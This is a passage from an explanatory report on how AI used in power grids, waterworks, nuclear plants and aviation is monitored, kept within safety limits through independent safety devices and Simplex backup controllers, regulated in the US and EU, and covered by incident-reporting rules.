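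| Advice to control rooms | Suggest actions to an operator | Mostly pilots and research |
| Direct control | Send commands to equipment | Documented in data-centre cooling; simulator studies for small grids |

Even regulators lack a full list of the ways utilities use AI. Connecticut's attorney general said in October 2026 that the state's utilities use AI but that the extent is not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). New York ordered its utilities in September to start reporting their uses, which include facility inspections and outage modelling (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026).

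Among AI uses in infrastructure, forecasting has the best record. The French electricity company EDF has for years relied on statistical learning for its main demand forecast. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, argues that machine learning makes forecasts more accurate and can give control rooms faster recommendations.

Maintenance is the other common use, but poor records limit it. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. In T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, a panel on inspections raises a similar concern, that utilities need to know why the software flagged a defect before they send a crew.

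AI advice for control rooms is at an earlier stage. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a US national laboratory and Amazon testing such tools in the laboratory's own control centre, on problems such as where to cut power during a wildfire. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced research awards for 278 AI projects, several of them on running the grid, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. The awards don't show that any control room uses the results.

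The clearest public account of direct control is *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), which describes how Google let AI run the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the selected action to the plant. Energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures are the company's own, and an overheated data centre endangers fewer people than a failed waterworks.

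### Limits outside the AI

The oldest protection is a safety system with its own sensors and logic. Traffic signals in the United States have a conflict monitor, a separate device that switches a junction to flashing lights if it detects green signals for conflicting directions. An AI that mistimes the signals can cause a traffic jam, but the monitor should still prevent conflicting greens. This works only if the safety system is independent of the AI, because a faulty sensor that both rely on can make them fail together.

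A second protection is a hard limit on each command. Suppose AI sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks. The local controller might keep the dose between 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre and let it change by at most 0.1 every ten minutes. If a faulty model set the dose to 5 milligrams per litre, the controller would raise it to no more than 1.5, and gradually enough to give staff time to notice.

Google checked the AI's commands twice, first in the cloud against limits that its operators had set, then at the plant against a separate list. The system also discarded low-confidence actions. Staff could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that the company gave up some possible energy savings by keeping the AI within a narrow range.

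Fixed limits can't catch every danger, because a series of permitted commands can still lead to an unsafe state. A pump speed that is harmless when a tank is half empty may make the tank overflow when it is nearly full. The safety check therefore has to depend on the plant's current state as well as the command.

### One takeover, step by step

The Simplex architecture keeps AI within safe limits by pairing an advanced controller with a simple, verified one. The advanced controller, often a neural network, performs well, but nobody can prove it safe. A decision module switches between the two. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit the advanced controller's authority, since fully verifying it may be impossible.

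*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies a Simplex architecture to a microgrid, a small power network that can run separately from the main grid. A neural network controls the voltage from a solar installation. The backup is a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power.

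The decision module relies on a function h, called a barrier certificate. It is negative in every unsafe state. If it is positive when the backup takes over, a mathematical proof guarantees that the backup will keep the system safe. The example below simplifies the method to one voltage, which must stay within 5% of its target, and uses invented numbers:

h = 1 − (deviation in % / 5)²

1. The voltage is 4% above target, so h is 0.36.
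2. The neural network proposes a command that would raise the deviation to 4.8% by the next control period. The module predicts that h would fall to 0.08.
3. The module subtracts the largest possible error in its prediction, here 0.10. The result is below zero, so it rejects the command and puts the backup in charge. The voltage has not yet broken any limit.
4. The backup brings the deviation down to 3%, and h rises to 0.64. The module returns control only if h is at least four times its current change per period. That change is 0.18, and four times 0.18 is 0.72, so the backup stays in charge.
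5. One period later the deviation is 2.25%, h is 0.80, and its change per period is 0.10. Since 0.80 is more than 0.40, the neural network gets control back.

The module also checks that the voltage and other measurements are far enough from their operating bounds before it accepts a command and before it returns control. In the original Simplex design, the backup kept control permanently once it took over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it while the backup is in charge. The rule for returning control only prevents constant switching, and safety doesn't depend on it because the backup can always take over again.

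Damare and colleagues tested their design in a simulator that the power industry uses, but not on a physical microgrid. The design kept the simulated system safe even when they attacked the neural network. The proof assumes that the sensors are accurate and that the mathematical model matches the plant. If a utility adds a battery or replaces a cable, the old certificate may no longer be valid, so the utility should recheck the safe region after every significant change in equipment.

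A cautious safe region also limits what the advanced controller can do, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. To enlarge the verified region, they propose several verified backups, with the system choosing among them as conditions change. They developed the method for mobile robots, so its value for a power grid or waterworks is still unproven.

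Operators should count how often the backup system takes over from the AI. A neural network that has drifted may trigger the backup 20 times a day instead of twice. The plant stays safe, but the AI is no longer useful, and operators can see this from the count without waiting for an accident.

Limits on each controller don't guarantee that a whole network will run well. RAND's working paper *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which overall performance declined as more grid operators used AI, because those without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves. An operator checking only its own system could not detect such a problem.

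### When a forecast gets worse

Grid operators protect against forecast errors differently, because a forecast doesn't send commands. They keep reserve, which is generation they can call on quickly if demand is higher than expected.

Suppose demand is 10,000 megawatts and an AI forecast has an average error of 2%, or 200 megawatts. The operator holds 600 megawatts of reserve for forecasting errors, separate from what it needs if a power station fails. The average error then rises to 4%, or 400 megawatts. An older statistical forecast, with an average error of 3%, is still running in the background. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the effects are:

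| Average error | Hours in which 600 MW is too little | Reserve needed to cover 99% of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 580 MW |
| 3% | 5.5% | 870 MW |
| 4% | 11.6% | 1,170 MW |

The shortfalls rise from one hour in 120 to about one in nine. In those hours, the operator has to import power, pay large customers to use less or, as a last resort, cut some customers off.

The cumulative sum chart described earlier, with its limit at 4, would take three or four days on average to detect this rise. By then the reserve would have been too small for about nine hours. The operator therefore also needs a faster rule. For example, it could raise the reserve to 1,170 megawatts whenever errors use up the 600 megawatts in two separate hours of one day. If the average error is 4%, this rule has a 78% chance of being triggered on the first day. If it is 2%, the rule would be triggered about once every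 two months. Real errors cluster, so the true figures would differ, but faster detection is worth an occasional day of unnecessary reserve.

Extra reserve gives staff time to look for the cause, but they can't rely on it for long. At an assumed price of $10 per megawatt per hour, another 570 megawatts would cost about $137,000 a day. The operator should first check for a broken feed, such as a weather service that has stopped updating. If it finds no quick repair and the older forecast has been more accurate for several days in a row, it should restore that forecast and lower the reserve to 870 megawatts.

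The AI forecast can keep running in the background while operators use the older one. It would be sensible for them to switch back only after the AI forecast has been more accurate for, say, two weeks, so that the control room doesn't keep alternating between the two.

### The French lockdown of 2020

Restoring an older forecast helps only if the same problem hasn't affected it too. In March 2020 France closed nonessential businesses, and weekday electricity demand began to look like Saturday demand. The error in EDF's forecasts rose from its usual level of around 1% to around 5% in the first weeks, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

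In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), EDF researchers Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude tested ways to adapt demand forecasts to the lockdown. Their standard model forecasts demand by adding up the effects of temperature, time of year, type of day and recent demand, then correcting for its own latest errors. The table gives average forecast errors.

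| Forecast | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model using only past demand | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Standard model | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Adaptive model, told when the lockdown began | Not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Falling back on the simple model would have made matters worse, because the lockdown had disrupted it too. The adaptive model instead changed the weight of each effect as new data arrived. It did much better when the researchers entered the fact that a sudden break had occurred. A version without that information had an error of 3.66% in the first month. A person who reads the news can evidently supply information that appears only slowly in the demand data.

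Another version used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. It was the most useful version in the first two days, but its error was 6.09% in the last period, after Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

The combined forecast gave more weight to the models that had recently helped most. One model treated every day as a Saturday and on its own had an error of 6.09% in the first month. Adding it still cut the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much. An operator that keeps only the most accurate forecast can't offset errors in this way.

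The gains would probably be somewhat smaller in live forecasting. Obst and colleagues used recorded temperatures, whereas a live forecast relies on predicted ones, and they designed their methods after the break.

Rooftop solar changes electricity demand over months and years, so continuously adapting a forecasting model works better for it than for a sudden change such as a lockdown. *DA-LSTM* (2023) found that only a few forecasting methods dealt with concept drift, and proposed a neural network that adapts to it. To keep the model from adapting to a broken meter's readings, an operator can run an unadapted version alongside it and have someone investigate when their forecasts differ too much.

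### The joint guidance of December 2025

The broadest official advice on AI in operational technology is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Its four principles tell operators to:

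- understand AI, including its risks and how to develop it securely
- consider whether AI suits the particular plant, compared with established technology
- set up governance, testing and clear responsibilities
- build in oversight and failsafes

The more specific advice covers most of the working cycle:

| Subject | Advice to operators |
|---|---|
| Model drift | Set safe operating bounds, look for anomalies, and fix thresholds for returning to a system without AI |
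| Logging | Record inputs, outputs and times, and log the AI under its own identity |
| Human decisions | Involve operators in critical actions, and add points where a person can intervene if AI changes the control logic |
| Failsafes | Make sure that conventional automation or manual control can replace the AI, and include this in incident plans |
| Vendor terms | Require vendors to disclose AI features and where models run, to report signs of improper advice, and to let the operator disable AI features |

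The guidance also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. This is a good reason not to rely on human approval alone, since a person has time to review a maintenance plan but not to approve each voltage adjustment in a microgrid.

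All of this guidance is voluntary, and it gives no figure for acceptable drift and no interval for reviews. Its main worked example is a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The plan's target for false alarms is only that they be "rare", so an operator would have to set a number before using the plan to judge a product.

CISA prefers that plants send data out of their networks without giving outside systems permanent access. NSA (2025), the US National Security Agency's summary, repeats this advice. In Google's cooling system, by contrast, a cloud service sent commands into the plant every five minutes. Blocking inbound access protects a plant from attackers, but AI that controls equipment directly then has to run on site.

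### Old equipment and isolated networks

Pumps, relays and their controllers can stay in service for decades, while an AI product may change every few months. Older equipment often lacks standard data formats and spare computing power. Latitude Media's *The state of utility AI adoption* quotes Ruth Scotti, who formerly led innovation at the Michigan utility Consumers Energy, warning that a data-rich product could overwhelm a utility's existing system.

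Updates are also harder to install in a plant's control system than in a hospital's record system. A plant that runs day and night may stop for maintenance only once or twice a year, and engineers don't want to change control software at any other time. The joint guidance recommends continuously updating models with new data, which is feasible when the AI runs on a separate computer and only gives advice. But a repair to AI inside a controller may have to wait months, so the operator needs a way to switch off the AI without stopping the plant.

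Isolating AI systems from outside networks further delays corrections. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from a US energy laboratory, says that reliability rules for North American grids currently allow no cloud services in grid operations, and describes plans for language models that run on site, even on a laptop. A local copy prevents unannounced changes, but someone has to carry in each correction, test it and keep the earlier version.

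Failure data are scarce, and the feedback loop seen in hospitals makes them scarcer, because a bearing that the crew replaces after a warning can no longer fail. But engineers can examine the old part in a workshop, a check that doctors usually lack. If a utility replaces 40 flagged bearings in a year and finds serious wear in 28, the model's positive predictive value is 70%, assuming serious wear is a fair substitute for failure. Unflagged bearings that break down reveal some of the cases the model missed.

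An operator can simulate rarer faults in a test copy of the system. The joint guidance recommends starting on test equipment, then adding real hardware, before using the AI in the live plant. These tests only show how the AI handles faults that engineers thought of.

### Keeping manual operation possible

CISA warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested for doctors. The agency advises training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. An operator can hear that a pump is running badly even when the data feed is faulty.

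Manual fallback requires enough staff as well as training. Suppose a water company has 12 pumping stations, and running them by hand means visiting each one every two hours, at 40 minutes a visit including travel. That is eight hours of work every two hours, which takes four people. If the company cut its night shift to two after installing AI, it could not run all the stations by hand at night, however well trained those two were.

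The choice of fallback also depends on how quickly the process can become unsafe. A town with six hours of water in its reservoirs can wait for staff to arrive, but voltage in a microgrid can leave its safe range long before anyone reaches a switch. The microgrid's first fallback therefore has to be an automatic controller like the one in the Simplex design.

An operator can test whether staff can manage without the AI by switching it off on a planned day and timing how long they take to get the plant running steadily. If they take four hours and the reservoirs hold enough water for six, the margin is two hours. The operator should also run the drill at night and on weekends, and repeat it when experienced staff retire.

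## Who oversees AI in infrastructure once it is running?

No single regulator oversees AI in all infrastructure. Power grids, reactors, aircraft and waterworks each have their own regulators, whose rules mostly cover any equipment that affects safety, whether or not it uses AI. A company that installs a model in a nuclear plant therefore takes on many duties, while a small water utility that installs a similar model takes on few.

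### Electricity

After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the US grid compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

Several standards apply to AI without mentioning it. Companies that run transmission lines must assess the state of their network at least every 30 minutes. They must also have a procedure for judging the quality of the data and analysis they use, and a monitor that warns staff if the alarm software fails, as it did in Ohio in 2003. These duties cover a model if it contributes to the assessment. But the company decides what quality is good enough, and no standard limits a model's error. The standards generally apply only to the high-voltage network. State commissions oversee local distribution, and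 New York began asking its utilities about AI only in September 2026.

NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarises. The white paper creates no duties. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Energy Department, focus on how AI could improve reliability.

### Nuclear power

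Operators of American nuclear plants must monitor important equipment against performance goals and correct the problem when it falls short. They may change equipment without prior approval only if the change passes several tests. A change fails one of these tests if the new equipment could malfunction with a result that the plant's safety analysis did not consider. Engineers can list the ways a relay fails, but they would struggle to complete such a list for a neural network. A cautious operator would therefore seek approval or keep the network away from safety equipment.

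Britain and Canada rely on licence conditions that apply to any technology. Britain's conditions cover modifications, regular testing and a review of the whole safety case, usually every ten years. That interval is sensible for concrete and pipework but may be too long for a model, which can drift many times between reviews.

The three countries' regulators began working together on new technologies in 2022, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. They published their joint paper on AI in September 2024. It covers existing engineering principles, human factors, system design, life-cycle management and documentation, according to slides from WINS (2024). CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

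The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. The NRC is now working with French and German organisations on software that analyses written reports of events at plants. The software may help regulators do their own work, but it gives plants no guidance on how to monitor a model. A May 2025 executive order also required the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026, so the favourable review partly concerns rules the agency has had to reconsider.

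### Aviation

Aviation has the strongest duties for equipment in service. An aircraft's maker must collect and investigate reports of failures, and its operator must follow an approved maintenance programme. If a regulator finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can order every operator of that type to inspect, repair or ground their aircraft.

Regulators can also ground aircraft because of faulty software. They grounded the entire Boeing 737 MAX fleet in March 2019, but only after conventional flight-control software had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

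The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in adapting these rules to AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it says would respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the specifications to each part of aviation, but EASA's September 2026 account of its work doesn't list it. In June the agency released a draft concept paper, which it says extends its technical guidance to more kinds of AI. The specifications and the concept paper are still proposals.

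EASA's approach is to scrutinize a tool more closely the more people rely on its outputs without checking them. According to EASA (2026), a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that check, the tool should meet a standard that reflects the risk. A model that suggests extra engine inspections would probably need little scrutiny, while one that an airline uses to postpone inspections would need much more.

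### Water

Oversight is much weaker in the water sector. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer. Federal law mainly regulates the water and has few rules for the software that treats it. For example, the disinfectant in treated water from rivers and lakes must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours where the water enters the pipes. A utility can break this rule if a model adds too little chlorine, just as it can if a valve fails.

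How quickly a water utility notices that its AI is adding too little disinfectant depends on the utility's size. A utility that serves more than 3,300 people must measure the disinfectant continuously, but one that serves 500 or fewer is allowed to take just one sample a day. If the AI at one of these small utilities starts to underdose an hour after the daily sample, the fault could go unnoticed for 23 hours.

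State inspectors usually visit water systems every three years. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check the cybersecurity of control systems during these visits. Three states and two water associations challenged the instruction, a court suspended it, and the EPA withdrew it that October. The EPA has no binding rule specifically on AI in water treatment, and an instruction to inspect AI could meet the same resistance.

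### Europe's definition of a safety component

The EU has added a law specific to AI on top of its sector rules. The AI Act treats certain infrastructure systems as high-risk, which from December 2027 will bring monitoring duties like those described for hospitals. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains the three conditions in the European Commission's draft guidelines:

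- The maker intends the system to be a safety component.
- The system helps to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- The operator is a "critical entity", meaning that its government has formally designated it as essential.

The same model could therefore be high-risk at a designated city waterworks and outside these rules at a small utility nearby.

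A component qualifies as a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the first test. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify. The amended law keeps the second test, so a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, even if its maker sells it as a way to save money.

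The draft guidelines do more to exclude infrastructure tools, because they require a system to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly. AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the Commission's nonbinding examples, some of which appear here:

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand, if separate systems handle safety |
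| Water | Measuring water pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | None given |
| Gas | None given | Predicting pipeline maintenance, if separate safety systems keep working |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; detecting heavy objects on weak bridges | Analysing traffic without changing the signals |

Forecasting and predictive maintenance, the most common uses of AI in infrastructure, would therefore mostly fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules can still cover a maintenance tool if it detects faults that, left unrepaired, could directly compromise the infrastructure. They would probably cover a model that is the only check for cracks in a high-pressure gas pipe.

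The 2026 law also removed machinery, which includes many industrial pumps, from the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. The AI Act's rules for machinery would have started on the same date, so the wait matters mainly if the Commission is late, as it was with the template for monitoring plans. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that technical standards can't replace legal protections until the new requirements apply. They also warn that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude AI-supported braking.

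### Two borderline cases

Suppose a company sells software that flags unusual voltage patterns on a grid. If the company tells staff in the manual to use the flags when deciding whether to shut down a line, the system is high-risk under the draft examples. If it presents the flags as one of several early warnings of an outage, the system probably isn't high-risk. The Commission reasons that staff can run the grid without these warnings and that a false warning does not itself cause an outage.

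That reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which become more dangerous as staff come to rely on the software. It also rests partly on the human operator's role, although Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the same guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. If a utility knowingly starts using the second product for shutdown decisions, it changes the product's purpose and can take on the maker's legal duties. But reliance can grow without such a decision, for example when the utility retires an older alarm.

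The other case is a model that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand every 15 minutes. The AI Act Service Desk acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead electricity traders and affect grid stability. It still places the model outside the high-risk category because the link to harm is indirect.

This is reasonable if one company uses the forecast and the grid has enough reserve, but less convincing if many companies act on the same forecast. Suppose ten companies each have a typical error of 50 megawatts, and the grid has 400 megawatts in reserve. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical total is about 158 megawatts, which the reserve would usually cover. If all ten follow the same wrong forecast, the total is 500 megawatts, which is more than the reserve.

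The Commission applies the failure test more broadly to products. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient and counts as a safety component because its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A bad grid forecast is less directly linked to injury, but it could affect far more people.

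Makers classify their own systems. If a maker accepts that its system is on the Act's high-risk list but claims an exemption, it has to document its reasons and register the system, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explains. Authorities can review the decision and penalise a maker that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. But if the maker decides that its forecast is not a safety component, the system isn't on the list and the maker doesn't have to register it, so authorities would have to find it by other means.

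The scope of the infrastructure category could still change. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded. Addleshaw Goddard reports that, in a separate review in May, the Commission said it would monitor proposals to extend the category to systems integral to reliability and continuity. That extension could cover many of the forecasts that the draft guidelines leave out.

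### The American approach

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for infrastructure. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that set out roles for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It encouraged operators to monitor how their AI systems performed and share the results with developers.

The framework soon lost its political support. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that had led to it, and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees, including the AI safety board that had helped write the framework. Operators can still follow the framework, which was always voluntary, but the joint guidance of December 2025 gives more specific advice on operational technology.

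Later federal policy has favoured lighter regulation. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats to critical infrastructure. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. It is unclear how far the order could affect utility oversight. New York's reporting requirement may be easier to defend than a general AI law, because states have regulated utilities for more than a century.

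The main powers therefore remain with the sector agencies:

| Body | What it can do about unsafe equipment, with or without AI |
|---|---|
| FERC and NERC | Fine grid companies and require them to correct violations |
| NRC | Order changes, suspend a licence or shut down a reactor |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Order inspections and repairs, or ground a type of aircraft |
| EPA and state water agencies | Enforce limits on water quality and issue emergency orders |
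| CISA | Advise private utilities, without power to make them switch off a tool |

### Do existing safety rules suffice?

There is a good case for relying on existing infrastructure rules, because they apply to the hazard whatever technology causes it. A nuclear operator has to keep the reactor cool whether a person, a relay or a neural network controls the pumps, so lawmakers don't need a new rule for each invention. Regulators also have decades of experience with how plants fail, and many can shut down an unsafe one. A detailed AI rule could be outdated before a utility finishes installing the system it covers. The NRC's review supports this view, although it examined the text of the rules and did not test them on a plant using AI.

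These rules, however, assume equipment whose behaviour engineers can specify and test. In conventional aircraft software, engineers trace each part of the program to a requirement and test it. A neural network that recognises runways has no separate piece of code for a wet runway at dusk. EASA acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of learned systems, which also depends heavily on data. NERC's standards also allow up to six years between tests of some protective relays and twelve for others, which is far too long for a model that can drift within weeks.

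Frequent updates make the problem worse. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, an operator needs about 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or nearly three and a half years. If the maker updates the model every month, each version runs for about 730 hours. A month without a dangerous failure shows only that the rate is probably below one in 240 hours. Plants can pool their operating hours, but only if they run the same version under similar conditions.

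An independent safety device can keep most of an AI's dangerous commands from reaching the equipment. If the AI gives a dangerous command once every 240 hours, and a conventional device fails to block one such command in 1,000, then one would reach the equipment about every 27 years. Engineers can specify and test that device under existing rules, without having to prove that the AI is safe.

Existing rules seem strongest for AI that controls equipment within independently enforced limits. They are weaker for forecasts and advice, where the only check may be a person who has come to trust the system. Regulators could close part of this gap without a separate AI law by requiring utilities to set an error limit for each forecast they rely on and to show inspectors what they did when errors exceeded it.

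## How do incidents get reported, and do the lessons return?

Incident reporting starts from a single event that somebody noticed, whereas monitoring is a search for problems across many cases. Reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. But a report helps only if it reaches someone who can find the cause and the finding then reaches everyone else who uses the same product.

### One report, from the ward to the warning

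Suppose a hospital uses software that checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. One night it fails to flag a bleed, and the patient waits four hours for a diagnosis. Six things have to happen before other hospitals can benefit:

1. The radiologist who finds the bleed notices that the software did not flag it. This is easy to overlook, because an unflagged scan looks like any other scan in the queue.
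2. The radiologist suspects the software instead of blaming a busy night. In a survey by ECRI, an American nonprofit that works on patient safety, 35% of 124 respondents were unsure whether they had come across an incorrect or misleading AI output in the past year.
3. The hospital saves the scan as the software received it, with the software version, the score and the alert threshold. An update or a routine deletion can destroy this evidence within days.
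4. Someone sends a report to the maker or a regulator. If the delay did the patient no serious harm, US law does not require the hospital to report it.
5. An investigator reruns the scan on the same version and finds that a new scanner setting produced thicker image slices, which the software skipped. Without the saved scan, the investigator can only guess.
6. The maker warns every hospital with the same scanner, and someone at each hospital reads the warning and changes the setting.

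No study has counted how many events are lost at each step. The first two steps probably lose the most, because an event that nobody connects with AI leaves no record.

Even an investigated incident report can mislead people who read only its category. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who got a negative result in January 2019 from HeartFlow, which analyses blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later had severe chest pain, and doctors found that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the error to an analyst's mistake, not the software. The event is still listed as an injury in the FDA's database.

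### Thresholds and deadlines

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Maker | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
| US device rules | Hospital | Death or serious injury that a device may have caused | 10 working days |
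| EU device law | Maker | Death or serious harm to health, or an event that might have led to either | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Maker | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Larger infrastructure operators, including many hospitals | Significant disruption, loss or damage | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month of that notice |
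| EU critical entities directive (CER) | Designated operators | Significant disruption of an essential service | 24 hours, then a detailed report within a month |
| US cyber-incident law of 2022 | Infrastructure companies that the final rule covers | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, once CISA's final rule is in force |
| US electricity emergency reports | Grid companies | For example, uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes | 1 hour |

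American hospitals report deaths to both the FDA and the maker, but normally report serious injuries only to the maker. They do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the FDA relies on makers to report those.

The EU's NIS2 directive and the US incident-reporting law define a cyber incident differently. NIS2 covers any event that compromises services or data, so an AI fault can qualify even if nobody attacked the system. The US law covers only unauthorised interference, so it would not require a utility to report a model that failed on its own. CISA also missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule that brings the US reporting duty into force.

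#### Article 73 of the AI Act

Article 73 covers events that "directly or indirectly" lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In September 2025, the Commission released a reporting form and draft guidance explaining these terms (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives an example of an indirect link, in which a wrong medical analysis causes harm only after a doctor acts on it.

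The threshold for infrastructure is much higher. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a disruption is irreversible if, for instance, the operator has to rebuild specialised equipment or the water supply is contaminated. A six-hour blackout that affects a million people and then ends completely might therefore not count, unless it hurts someone or seriously damages property.

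An operator that identifies a serious incident must tell the maker immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. The maker then investigates, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This rule protects evidence that an urgent update might erase. It need not delay the update much, since the maker can send an incomplete first report and add details later.

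For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights duties, and makers report injuries under device law. If software misses a tumour, the maker follows device law, but Article 73 may also apply if the software systematically performs worse for one ethnic group. The same limit applies to infrastructure AI whose maker is already subject to an equivalent reporting law. A software supplier outside those laws might have to report under Article 73 while the utility that uses its product reports the same event under NIS2.

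Article 73 formally started to apply on 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus left the AI Act's general start date unchanged, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and its postponement applies to a different chapter of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But like Article 72, Article 73 probably has no practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028. Comments on the draft guidance closed in November 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared.

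### Why a slow decline can trigger nothing

Suppose software that detects brain bleeds used to catch 90% of them and now catches 80%. A hospital with two bleeds a day used to have about 73 misses a year and now has 146. Each of the extra 73 looks the same as the 73 that everyone expected. If the label gives a sensitivity of 90%, a single missed bleed is not a malfunction, because the maker never promised that the software would catch them all.

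Babic and colleagues argue that errors in a device's probabilities may be visible only across many patients. If a device gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, that result alone can't be called an error, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. A reporting system that collects events one patient at a time has no way to record that miscalibration.

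The European duty to report a significant rise in less serious incidents comes slightly closer, but it depends on someone counting the incidents. The draft guidance on Article 73 includes "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. A drop is reportable only if it leads to one of the serious outcomes.

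The gap is just as wide in infrastructure. If a demand forecast's average error doubles, as in the earlier example, the grid operator may spend heavily on reserve capacity without any customer losing power. None of the rules in the table would require a report.

Babic and colleagues propose that makers send the FDA an update every three months if training data or conditions of use have changed, along with checks on performance. This would be a much better way to detect gradual decline than reports of individual events, but makers would still need outcome data from hospitals.

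### What the American records contain

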